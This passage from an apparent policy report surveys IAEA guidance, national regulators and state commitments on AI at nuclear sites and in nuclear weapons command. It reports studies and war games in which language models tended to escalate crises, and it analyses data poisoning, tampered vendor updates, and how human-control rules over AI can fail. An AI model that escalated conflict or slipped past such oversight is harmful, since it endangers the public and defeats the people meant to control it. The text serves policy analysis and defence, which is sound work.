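The same NTI proposal wants the design basis threat to include what attackers have already done "in the country or nearby regions", a geographic limit that suits AI badly. The limit makes sense for truck bombs, since gangs in one region tend to copy one another. But the attacker who used AI against the Mexican water utility could have been anywhere, and so could the next target. A European government might decide that Mexico was too far away to count. NTI partly deals with this by asking for lower-level guides to also cover "plausible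 but not yet demonstrated" capabilities, though this would carry more weight in INFCIRC/225 itself.

The proposed wording on digital systems is close to what Nilsson wanted, because falsification could include tampering with an AI model. It is less clear whether the duty would extend to the vendor. If someone corrupted the training data before the operator bought the product, the operator could argue that it had protected the system since it arrived.

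NTI and Case Lackner both want references to computer security throughout the document rather than in a separate chapter. The current text mentions cyber attacks in only two places. A separate chapter would make the subject easier to find, but it might suggest that computer security is optional.

Attackers can also gain access through staff. NTI points out that nearly every documented theft or sabotage whose details are known involved an insider, and proposes that states set up formal programmes against insider threats, with regular reviews. Case Lackner would add a warning about outsiders who manipulate staff into helping them, and expects AI to make such attempts more sophisticated.

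None of the incidents that NTI lists to show how the threat has changed involved AI, so its claims about AI rest on judgement. NTI also describes the 2019 attack on India's Kudankulam plant as aimed at "mission-critical" systems, although the malware got only into the administrative network. Its case for better computer security is still strong, because nuclear sites depend far more on digital systems than they did in 2011.

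### How much detail to include

Neither NTI nor Case Lackner suggests naming AI in the recommendations. NTI wants the text to be specific enough for regulators and visiting experts to measure a country against it, because otherwise it "risks appearing aspirational". But too much detail would discourage new methods and would not fit countries with different laws, budgets and enemies. Case Lackner adds that the new text has to last at least ten years, and nobody can predict which technologies will matter most by then.

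The pace of AI progress supports them. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would double about ten times (48 ÷ 4.7) in the 48 months between the start of drafting in 2025 and publication in 2029, a roughly thousandfold increase. The rate may well change, but on almost any assumption about it, a paragraph describing what AI could do in 2025 would be useless by 2029.

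However, the broad phrase "new and emerging technologies" also covers drones, 3D printing and quantum encryption, so a government could study drones, ignore AI and still say that it had followed the recommendation. A compromise would be to keep the phrase and have the guidance committee, which meets about twice a year, publish a short list of technologies that states should currently consider.

NTI proposes putting the details in the lower tiers of the series, which the IAEA can update more quickly. But those updates have been slow so far, as the long wait for the new guide on information security shows. The most recent computer security guides date from 2021, and Nilsson found that none of them specifically addresses AI.

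### The guides that will deal with AI

One technical guide covers the computer security of instrumentation and control systems, which measure things like temperature and pressure and operate a plant's pumps and valves. According to WNTI, the committee approved a revision of the guide in June 2025 to take account of AI, cloud computing and a wider range of operational technology.

Operators need to know whether an AI system may send commands to a valve or only read its position, whether a plant must repeat its security tests whenever the vendor updates the model, and how staff can prove that nobody has altered the software. CISA's advice covers some of these questions for industry in general. A nuclear guide could tie the same measures to the graded approach, so that requirements would be lighter for a research reactor than for a large power station.

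The IAEA was also preparing a technical document in 2025 on the safety and security implications of AI in nuclear power plants, research reactors and fuel factories. Because the document will not be part of the Nuclear Security Series, governments need not agree on every line and it could come out sooner, but it will also carry less authority with regulators. Alongside its research project on protecting AI systems, the agency started another in 2025 on uncrewed vehicles in the air, on land and at sea, and on defences against them. That project responds to Nilsson's concern about robots and drones.

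### Peer review missions

A country that wants an outside opinion can invite an IPPAS mission from the IAEA. The first took place in 1996 and the hundredth in 2023. According to NTI, only one-third of the countries with nuclear material or facilities have requested a mission in the past five years. The IAEA completed five missions between July 2024 and June 2025. At that rate, the agency would need about 27 years to visit each of the 137 parties to the Amendment once, although many have little to protect.

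The missions could still help with AI. Team members who have seen alarm software fail at one plant know what to ask at the next. They can also see confidential arrangements that no foreign government could read about. However, the guidance they use to assess a country barely covers AI. Until that changes, their advice on AI will depend on who is on the team.

Missions also appeal most to countries that are already confident in their nuclear security, since a government that has neglected AI has less reason to invite experts who would point this out. The IAEA announces every mission in a press release, subject to confidentiality, so the public may learn that a mission took place without learning what it found.

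NTI argues that the revised INFCIRC/225 should recommend peer review, but its draft sentence says only that missions "can provide States with valuable feedback". A firmer version would ask every country with Category I material to invite a mission every five years, say, and to include AI in the review. Some governments would resist that, and one determined objector could hold up the whole document.

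Political interest has also faded. World leaders held four summits on nuclear security between 2010 and 2016. Laura Holgate, a former US ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials* (2025) that the field has since been "in a phase of regression". She attributes this partly to newer risks that have drawn attention elsewhere and partly to earlier success. Voluntary measures depend on political interest because governments face no penalty for ignoring them.

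### Standards from outside the nuclear world

Nilsson also recommends making use of the standards that two private bodies write together. They are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards organisations. Of the eight publications Nilsson lists, these bear most directly on nuclear sites:

- ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI.
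- ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing the risks of AI.
- ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) surveys ways to assess whether a neural network still works when its inputs change.
- ISO/IEC TR 5469 deals with AI in systems that keep equipment safe.

Companies adopt such standards voluntarily, but an operator can make one binding by writing it into a contract. The hypothetical operator could buy alarm software only from vendors certified to ISO/IEC 42001. This costs the operator little, works across borders and needs no government action. It would be especially useful to a hospital or a small research reactor with no AI specialist.

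Of the four, though, only ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements that an outside body can certify. Its certificate shows that the vendor has procedures for managing AI, such as assigning responsibility and assessing risks, but not that the software can detect a person crawling through fog or resist someone who has spent months trying to fool it. The operator would still need tests like those at Sandia, and the vendor might present the certificate as a substitute for them. Nuclear regulators could reduce that risk by helping to write the next standards, as Nilsson suggests.

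### What governments have asked of the IAEA

The IAEA's member states pass a resolution on nuclear security at their General Conference each September. In the 2024 resolution they noted the "potential benefits and challenges" of AI. They asked the IAEA's staff to continue identifying these, explore whether the agency could offer countries technical help, and report on progress, but made no requests of governments on AI. A separate paragraph encourages governments to use the Nuclear Security Series "at their national discretion".

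The resolution did give the staff a mandate, which they need before they can spend much time on a new subject. The work in the IAEA's report for the following year was mostly preparatory. Besides the research project and the technical document, it included meetings where specialists discussed AI, such as a national workshop in Riyadh in January 2025. The agency did not report helping any country secure an AI system.

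This work took place under a four-year nuclear security plan that ran to the end of 2025. IAEA staff drafted a successor for 2026 to 2029, which was due to go to the agency's Board of Governors in September 2025. The plan sets priorities for money as well as staff. Because the IAEA relies heavily on voluntary contributions for its security work, governments that want help with AI may have to pay for it.

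The parties to the Amendment will hold their second review conference in Vienna in April 2027, five years after the first. The treaty requires these conferences to judge whether its text is still adequate in current circumstances, so delegates could debate whether the general principles cover AI. They could also make it easier to check whether parties apply the principles, without amending the treaty. Each party could agree to declare when it last reviewed its threat assessment and whether the review considered AI. A declaration this brief would tell an attacker almost nothing, but it would show other governments which parties had not yet considered AI.

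## What do national regulators ask of AI at nuclear sites?

IAEA guidance isn't due until 2029, so national regulators have to judge operators' current plans to install AI under existing rules. The nearest thing to a shared approach is *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which all regulate security as well as safety. The paper sets no requirements and isn't formal guidance. If one of the three regulators accepts an AI system, the others may still refuse it.

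### How much scrutiny a system gets

The three regulators sort AI systems by how much harm a failure could do and how far the system acts without a person. These examples from the hypothetical site with the plutonium vault show how the sorting might work:

| | A person can check the output first | Little or no time to check |
|---|---|---|
| A failure would do little harm | Software that suggests when to service the office lifts | Software that adjusts the office heating |
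| A failure could seriously affect safety or security | Software that proposes new patrol routes | A filter that discards fence alarms before a guard sees them |

The alarm filter would get the closest scrutiny, because nobody can review the alarms it hides. A system may also belong in a more serious group than it first appears to. The regulators give the example of AI that studies a turbine's maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. If the turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, the reactor also shuts down more often, which puts avoidable strain on its safety systems.

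For any of these systems, the operator starts with the standards for conventional equipment. For example, no standard specifically covers AI that advises staff in a reactor control room, but there are standards for control rooms, for safety software and for classifying equipment by importance. The operator works out which parts of these apply, lists the AI-related issues they don't cover, and explains how it will manage the remaining risk. Like CISA, the regulators also advise the operator to consider whether a simpler device would do.

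In 2024 the regulators knew of no method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail. They also thought testing alone could not give much assurance, because most AI systems have too many internal states to test. Their solution is to rely on the equipment around the AI, such as conventional controls that can limit its output to a safe range so that a bad answer does little harm. An operator would struggle to justify using AI where nothing besides the AI could prevent severe consequences.

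People are an unreliable part of that surrounding equipment. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and notice when it malfunctions, which they can't do with most modern AI. They may second-guess the AI, or trust it so much that they stop checking it. The regulators therefore want site operators to decide in advance how staff will notice a fault, how they will take control and when they may hand it back.

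Approval also can't be permanent, since models drift and retraining can introduce new errors. Moving a model to another building counts as a new use. Software that detects fires reliably in an auxiliary building may miss them in a room full of safety equipment, where conditions differ from its training data.

### Where security differs from safety

The three regulators say their principles apply to security but discuss it much less. They note that an attacker could exploit a system's training data, that many AI systems contain parts from open sources, and that showing that an AI system is secure may require new methods. They don't discuss attackers who use AI to break into a site's computers.

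An attacker may look for a single failure that defeats several layers of protection. If one vendor supplies both the camera software and the fence filter at the imagined site, a corrupted update could disable both. The regulators' advice to use diverse and separate systems is therefore even more valuable for security than for safety, provided the operator checks who supplies each layer.

Operating experience is also weaker evidence of reliability for a security system than for a pump. A fence alarm that has been quiet for five years may have had nobody to detect, so a regulator needs staged intrusions as well as a clean record.

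### Britain

British nuclear law is mostly performance-based. The operator must show that it has reduced risks to "as low as reasonably practicable". For an AI system, this means comparing it with the alternatives over the life of the plant. A civil site also needs a security plan that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has approved. In a policy paper, ONR (2024) explained how its approach to AI fits the government's five principles for all regulators, which include security, transparency and accountability.

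ONR has since tried out AI proposals in a *regulatory sandbox*, where regulators and companies work through a possible use before anyone applies for permission. The latest ran for seven months and ended in March 2026. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes how the participants wrote mock cases around three claims:

- The operator has defined well enough what the system must do.
- The system does it at the start.
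- The system will go on doing it.

Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station have proposed using AI to inspect X-ray-type images of welds. The software would separate clean welds from faulty ones, and a radiographer would review every image with a serious defect but only a sample of the rest. The target is to detect 90% of serious defects with 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard.

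Sampling the images the software cleared would catch few of the defects it missed. If the software misses 10% of defects and the radiographer samples 5% of the cleared images, the two together detect at most 90.5% (90% + 10% × 5%). The sample is more useful as a warning that the software is getting worse. The developers also had no images of normal welds in their training or test sets, so their test can't show how often the software would reject a good weld and create extra work.

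Another proposal would use software to pick out particular items in radioactive waste by sight, a job that people do now, and a conventional gamma detector to check the items picked. The software currently finds about 80% of these items, whereas the manual process puts no waste in the wrong category. If the detector checks only what the software picks, it will miss the other 20%. The operators want to keep their error-free record, so they would have to improve the software a great deal or check the remaining waste another way.

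ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals could not fit existing rules, but this was not a formal decision, and a separate team will assess any real application. The companies also chose a kind of AI that is fairly easy to assess. Each system does one task, learns from labelled examples and stops learning once installed. An AI agent that plans its own work would be much harder to assess.

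ONR wants operators to check the security of their AI supply chain continuously, not just once. They should know the origin of all third-party data, models and software, and vet their suppliers strictly. Operators can delegate some of this work but remain legally accountable. This is a demanding standard for an industry short of AI specialists. Sellafield, one of the four companies in the trial, pleaded guilty in 2024 to charges over its cyber security.

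In a joint white paper, ONR and Dragos address the subject that the three regulators left out. They list AI among the emerging cyber risks to British civil nuclear sites and recommend that operators write down how staff should confirm identities.

Research commissioned by ONR and published in April 2026 found that nobody had yet identified a suitable way to assure the safety and security of AI where failure would have significant consequences. It also found that operators could use AI successfully in many applications if they combined it with other technology. ONR plans to finish a handbook on sandboxes by the end of 2026 and to review progress on the proposals in early 2027.

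### The United States

In June 2023 the NRC began to review whether its rules were adequate for AI. It examined its regulations and more than 500 guides, and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient, though some needed clarification. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes a gap in the guides on radiation safety, which imply that only certified professionals may do certain tasks. A company that wanted to use a language model to monitor compliance with radiation rules and write reports would not know how much of that work the model was allowed to do. The NRC also identified a possible need for more guidance on software and staff training.

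The main security requirement is a 2009 federal rule that doesn't mention AI. It requires power reactor operators to protect the digital systems used for safety, security and emergency response from cyber-attack. An AI alarm filter at a reactor would be one of those systems, so the operator would have to defend it. The rule doesn't specify how to prove that nobody has tampered with a model's training data. The NRC is dealing with such questions case by case, as when it asked Sandia to assess the weaknesses of its perimeter filter.

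The NRC is replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" under an executive order of 29 September 2026, according to its *Super Intelligence* (2026). The new term covers the same technology, including simple image recognition.

### Canada

According to Lee and Cormier in *The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission*, the CNSC considers its rules largely "technology neutral", so it can assess an application to use AI without writing new ones. Canada has no general law on AI either. A CNSC official said in a briefing published by the law firm Gowling WLG that a proposed one had died with the larger bill that contained it.

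The CNSC may not be ready to judge every application it can accept. *Assessment Methodology for Prioritizing Regulatory Readiness for Advanced Technologies* (Baskey and Moss, 2026) ranked 30 technologies for the CNSC by their relevance to nuclear power, commercial prospects, acceptance and regulatory readiness. It rated generative AI and remote operation of nuclear facilities as high priorities with low readiness. The ranking relied on expert judgement and partly on AI, so the exact scores deserve little weight, but it suggests that the regulator needs more specific guidance soon.

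The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Regulatory consultations* lists drafts of two documents, on general nuclear security and on high-security sites, as "paused". The commission's wider *Regulatory Framework Modernization Strategy* is a plan to remove outdated requirements and possibly add new ones for emerging technologies.

### A mock case for seven countries

The three regulators also take part in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's regulatory laboratory, which studies hypothetical cases. The laboratory will run four exercises between March 2025 and August 2027, according to NEA's *International RegLab Project*. It doesn't offer a faster route through licensing or endorse products.

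NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* describes the first exercise, in which about 30 regulators, operators, vendors and other specialists from seven countries spent two days on a mock case in Toronto in October 2025. The AI in this case compared real-time readings from many sensors and looked for departures from the plant's normal pattern. It was meant to detect faults early, track changing risks, plan maintenance and justify running the plant closer to its operating limits.

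The last of those aims is the riskiest because if the AI overestimates a reactor's safety margin, the operator may rely on margin that doesn't exist. The participants insisted on several different barriers for such uses. For instance, a physics model or a set of fixed rules could check the AI's answer, or the AI could supplement a conventional calculation.

They also concluded that AI must show how it reached an answer, in a form auditors can check, but that this isn't enough where the stakes are high. An explanation helps only if somebody reads it in time and can recognise a mistake. The other main difficulty was data. The participants wanted independent checks on the data, records of its origin, and tight limits that stop the AI from working in conditions it wasn't trained on. These measures would also make tampering harder, although NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use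 in nuclear power plant operations* mainly highlights findings about safety.

Nuclear News reports that participants also thought legal responsibility could shift if a regulator can see a plant's readings as they arrive. That would weaken the principle that the operator is responsible for its own site. If an accident follows a warning that both the regulator and the operator missed, people will ask why the regulator didn't act.

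The report recommends working groups to write good practice for AI in nuclear plants, including how to test it and where to set its limits. In May 2026 about 40 people met in Jeju, South Korea, for the next exercise, on AI agents that plan maintenance with and without human supervision. The report on that exercise has not yet been published, and the following exercise will cover remote operation, according to NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026). A 2025 presentation of NEA's *International RegLab Project* (2025) listed AI and cyber security as another possible topic, but only the last of the four exercises could still cover it.

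Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority is a member, though it doesn't appear to have published AI rules of its own. South Korea takes part through a research institute. China, Russia and India were not among the seven countries, so the laboratory's conclusions don't cover regulators responsible for a large share of the world's new reactors.

### The IAEA's guide to using AI

Countries with less expertise can start with the IAEA's 2025 publication *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*. It introduces current uses of AI and covers system management from design to retirement, data handling, explainability and how staff work with AI. According to the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, the IAEA treats AI as an aid under human control, never as a replacement for human expertise.

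The guide is part of the IAEA's series on nuclear energy, not the Nuclear Security Series, so it is written for people who build and run plants and has no standing as security guidance. The IAEA's planned technical document on safety and security should fill some of that gap. ONR chairs the work, which was still under way in April 2026.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU has gone furthest in writing law for AI systems themselves. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models and stricter duties for "high-risk" uses, which include AI that serves as a safety component in supplying electricity. The vendor of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and protect the system from attack. The operator must assign trained people to supervise it.

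How the Act would apply to a nuclear site depends on the task. Mykolas Romeris University (2026), in Lithuania, analysed software that uses machine learning to detect anomalies in industrial control systems, and concluded that its classification depends on its intended purpose and where it is used. At the hypothetical site:

- Software that shuts down an overheating pump in the power reactor would probably be high-risk.
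- Software that only looks for hackers would probably not be, because the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cyber security.
- The same pump software in the research building might not be, since that building supplies no electricity.
- Software that watches employees for unusual behaviour could be high-risk under a different heading, which covers the monitoring of workers.

These categories protect the public's safety and rights, and they don't follow the graded approach. The Act could therefore impose lighter duties on an alarm at the vault, which holds the site's most dangerous material, than on a pump controller.

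The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it. A government might argue that guarding plutonium is a matter of national security, though the argument would be weaker for a commercial product that shops and warehouses also use. If the argument succeeded, only the nuclear regulator would be left to check the system.

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for some products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But EU data protection law already applies. Mykolas Romeris University points out that security logs may contain names, device identifiers and records of administrators' actions, so an operator needs a lawful way to collect and keep them even if it only wants to catch intruders.

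### Pressure to move faster

Governments are pressing regulators to move faster, mainly to get reactors built. In Britain, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) proposed radical reform to the prime minister. The government accepted all 47 recommendations, including a programme to increase the use of AI, and Keir Starmer called existing rules "too cautious and too slow" (Baker, *Overhaul of safety and environment rules will make UK ‘nuclear nation’*). ONR has promised in its corporate plan to be "less risk-averse and more open to innovation". In April 2026 the NRC proposed a quicker licensing route for microreactors, which could power data centres, with its chair aiming for "safety, scale, and speed" (Acharya, 2026, *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing*).

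Delaying the use of AI could postpone savings and safety improvements. Sellafield has published an estimate that better measurement of waste sludge, one of the uses in ONR's trial, could save £100 million to £500 million. Robots and AI could also keep workers away from radiation. ONR argues that performance-based rules suit a fast-changing technology better than prescriptive ones, which would need years of work on standards. The three regulators agreed in 2024 that nuclear standards for AI were unlikely to arrive soon, so a regulator that insisted on them would in effect ban AI.

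A goal is useful only if the regulator can tell whether an operator has met it. That is hard when nobody can calculate how often an AI component will fail and few inspectors understand how such components work. Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy told an IAEA symposium in December 2025 that AI could reduce the human share of running a plant to 5%. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, which reported the speech, objected that AI increases the need for strong, independent regulation.

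Regulators are also turning to AI for their own work. At a workshop in March 2026, officials from 15 countries compared AI tools, including software that summarises documents and searches regulations, according to the NEA. In 2025, ONR was considering using AI to help draft safety assessments, according to *AI & Nuclear Regulation* (2025), the anti-nuclear group Salisbury CND's digest of a trade press report. In the United States, the Energy Department has demonstrated a tool from the company Everstar that drafts a chapter of a licence application.

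AI could do routine reading for inspectors and leave them more time for hard judgements. But if an applicant's model omits a weakness from a security plan, a similar model at the regulator may omit it from the summary too, and the human reviewer would see two documents that agree. Regulators could reduce this risk by having a specialist read the most important parts, such as the protection of a vault, before seeing any AI summary. This would use some of the time AI was meant to save, but only on a small part of each application.

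## What is proposed for AI in nuclear weapons command?

Governments and armed forces run the systems a president would use to order a nuclear strike, and civilian regulators have no authority over them. AI is beginning to be used in the work around those systems. NTI and others count this as nuclear security in the wider sense, which includes preventing nuclear war. Their main fear is that AI will lead a government to launch nuclear weapons by mistake.

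*Nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3) are the systems through which leaders receive warning of an attack and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. In China the term mainly refers to software for command and control, while the American definition covers everything from watching for an attack to directing the forces, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Two governments that promised to limit AI in "NC3" might therefore be promising different things.

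### Where AI could enter

AI could help with four kinds of work:

- For warning, it could compare signals from satellites and radars and pick out a missile launch.
- For analysis, it could sift intelligence and summarise what an adversary seems to be doing.
- For planning, it could suggest targets and show the likely consequences of each option.
- For communications, it could watch the networks for hackers and respond to them.

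Nobody outside the governments knows how much AI is used in nuclear command. Several nuclear-armed states have explored AI for early warning, but in October 2025 Su and colleagues knew of no direct link between AI and the networks that would let a country launch its missiles before enemy warheads land. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) calls AI's role in nuclear operations an "emerging reality", citing the use of AI in the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran.

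AI could make a mistaken launch less likely by giving leaders more time to decide, but they could lose that time if the other side also used AI to act faster. Suppose a president has ten minutes between the first signal and the deadline for a decision, and analysts need six of them, leaving the president four. Software that did the analysis in one minute would leave the president nine. If the other side's use of AI then cut the whole period to five minutes, the president would have four again, and analysts would have had no time to check the software. The *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) makes this argument in general terms. It was written by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of AI, and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai.

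### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

A system has a "human in the loop" if it cannot act until a person approves. This requirement would stop a computer from launching missiles by itself, but a person could still approve a launch because of a false report.

In 1983, a partly automated Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. Today, an officer in his position might receive a warning that AI had already checked against other sources and explained in confident prose. The officer might trust the software too much to check it, a tendency researchers call *automation bias*. Regulators have the same worry about reactor operators.

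Experts interviewed for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), an NTI study, worried about "good decisions based on bad information". One observed that a language model can instantly produce a detailed, polished briefing. A president might assume that staff had thought hard about it when nobody had. Another pointed out that a leader under extreme time pressure chooses from options that planners prepared in advance, and an adversary might be able to predict the choice. Adversaries could also send fake audio or video of a trusted adviser, or make the leader doubt a real warning.

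Developers have little real data for training AI on nuclear crises, because such crises have been rare and there has been no nuclear war since 1945. Su and colleagues cite studies and war games in which language models tended to escalate. The main study they cite, from 2024, tested much weaker models than today's, so its results may not apply to current ones. Newer models are also hard to test because real cases remain scarce.

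In May 2025 India fired cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of the missiles carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use more AI. A person with 30 seconds to decide can do little more than accept or reject the software's output.

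### What "human control" could mean

Nearly every proposal calls for "human control", but governments have not agreed on what it is. These are three possible meanings:

| Meaning | What the person does | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves each action before the system takes it | The person approves a false warning |
| Human on the loop | Watches the system and can stop it | The system acts before the person notices the mistake |
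| Human judgement | Decides beforehand what the system may do | Conditions change after the decision |

The United States uses the third meaning for conventional weapons. Its policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", partly because nobody can steer a missile continuously from launch to impact. For nuclear weapons, it promises to follow the stricter first meaning. Russia objects to setting "forms and degrees of human involvement" for autonomous weapons. However, the head of its missile forces has said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons is "currently impractical", which does not rule it out for the future.

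Su and colleagues want nuclear-armed states to specify what people must do in each function of the command process. For warning, two governments might agree that a person must see the original radar data as well as the software's conclusion. For communications, they might allow software to block a hacker without human approval. Agreeing on such rules would take longer than signing a general promise, but it would give officials something specific to follow. Vladislav Chernavskikh, who co-wrote the report, similarly suggested in IPS's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026) that nuclear-armed states could start by formally recognising the principle of human control and spelling out what it means for nuclear weapons.

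The SIPRI report also proposes more limited steps. States could ban nuclear weapons that travel to their targets without human direction. The ban might have to include any autonomous vehicle that could carry conventional or nuclear warheads, since a government could otherwise claim that its vehicle was only for conventional ones. Researchers believe nobody operates such a weapon yet, which makes a ban easier. But Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, an autonomous nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, and would have to give it up or redesign it under a ban. Two countries such as India and Pakistan could also set up a hotline for incidents involving AI. The channel that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in September 2026 might serve this purpose, if the two governments decide that it covers nuclear forces.

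Officials from some countries without nuclear weapons have argued in private that the phrase "human control" could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Because of such objections, the United States left a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons out of a 2023 declaration on military AI for which it wanted wide support. The objection matters because these countries do most to keep the issue on the agenda, and because a promise limited to AI would not stop a leader from deliberately starting a nuclear war.

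### What governments have promised

Su and colleagues list several statements, none of which is a treaty:

| Date | Who | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | France, the United Kingdom and the United States | Human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| October 2022 | The United States | A human "in the loop" for all such actions |
| September 2024 | About 60 countries at a summit in Seoul on military AI, including France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States | Human control and involvement in nuclear decision-making |
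| November 2024 | China and the United States | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |

The word "informing" in the 2022 promises could cover an AI summary that persuades a president that an attack has begun. The statement by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government could keep that promise while AI prepared everything the leader saw. Biden left office two months after the statement, and the Future of Life Institute warned in February 2025 that new governments might not maintain the commitments of 2024.

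Su and colleagues found no clear official position from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. That year it also created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, both of which cover much wider subjects.

Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have given up nuclear weapons, had another opportunity to address the issue in April and May 2026, when they met in New York for a conference held about every five years. The first draft of the final document mentioned keeping human control over nuclear weapons. By the fourth revision, negotiators had dropped this and kept only milder language about discussing the risks and benefits of new technologies, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising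 Nuclear Risks* (2026). In *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, writes that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command.

Even the weaker text was not adopted, because the conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), this was mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme. AI did not cause the collapse, but the parties could agree on little about it during the drafting. The next conference is in 2031. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the treaty, so its conferences cannot commit every nuclear-armed state.

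### A joint declaration by five powers

The Future of Life Institute wants the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to jointly declare that people will remain responsible for nuclear decisions, including the systems that support those decisions. The proposal came out of unofficial talks among experts from the five countries between 2022 and 2024. Their governments could work towards the declaration through their regular talks on nuclear risks, or their leaders could first issue a short statement and leave officials to fill in the details. The UN Security Council could then endorse it. Afterwards the five would extend the agreement to all nuclear-armed states, and eventually to a wider system that also addresses terrorists' misuse of AI.

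The declaration would endorse a longer list of measures. Each country would regularly inspect and audit the AI in its own nuclear command. It would keep the launch command on a network completely separate from the systems that give warning and advice (an *air gap*), so that faulty software could not send an order. The five would promise not to hack one another's nuclear command or corrupt its data. They would also set up a quick way to tell one another when an AI system malfunctions.

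An air gap would not prevent a false warning from reaching a leader, who could still give the order. The institute therefore proposes that any AI used to detect threats should have a second source to compare it with. It also recommends research into backup software trained on different data. Suppose one warning system raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, or about once every three years. If a second system has the same rate and its mistakes are completely independent, both will raise a false alarm on the same day once in a million days:

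0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or about once in 2,700 years

But a second system helps much less if it was trained on the same pictures, because it may make the same mistakes. If it repeats one in ten of the first system's false alarms, both will be wrong together about once in 10,000 days, or every 27 years. A government might not realise it has this problem if it buys the systems from different companies that use the same underlying model.

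The institute thinks that a declaration "should be achievable" because the five have already made such statements alone or in small groups. That now looks optimistic, because SIPRI's researchers could not find a clear official Russian position eight months later, and Russia then resisted similar language at the treaty conference. The institute also lists ten obstacles, including mistrust, secrecy and the fear of losing an advantage. A declaration by four of the five would still be useful, but a Russian refusal would give the others a reason to hold back.

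### Fail-safe reviews

Governments can also act alone by carrying out a *fail-safe review*, a comprehensive check of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems for anything that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* gives examples of the protections these reviews consider, including coded locks that someone must activate before a weapon can fire, physical switches that prevent detonation, and a rule that no one person can launch a weapon. NTI wants periodic reviews by people independent of the forces they examine.

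The United States held its first nuclear fail-safe review in the early 1990s, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, to chair an independent committee. Its working groups studied security, technology, risk reduction, weapon systems, the command and control system, ways of destroying a weapon remotely, and devices that prevent unauthorised use, according to NTI's *핵무기 페일 세이프 및 위험감소 연방자문위원회 1992년 최종 보고서 요약* (2026), a Korean summary of the committee's 1992 report. The government later made improvements that the committee had identified. Only a redacted version of the report is public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the review changed.

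The next review came three decades later, when Congress required one in the defence act for 2022. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* describes the review's aim as strengthening protection against mistakes, including false warnings of an attack. The reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress, but their report is classified, so the public does not know what they concluded about AI.

NTI now wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct a review that covers AI. It warns that three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems mostly behave as their designers intended, that human judgement is central, and that testing can show whether a technology works. A review would need specialists in AI as well as in nuclear operations, since few people know both fields.

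Reviewers could, for example, follow a single doubt from a radar station to the president. Suppose the radar crew reports a possible launch and adds that the equipment has been faulty all week. Three AI tools then summarise the report one after another, and each has a 5% chance of leaving out the warning about the equipment. The chance that it survives all three is

0.95³ ≈ 0.86

The warning would fail to reach the president about one time in seven, even though each tool is 95% reliable and a person makes the final decision. Reviewers who checked only for a human in the loop would miss the problem.

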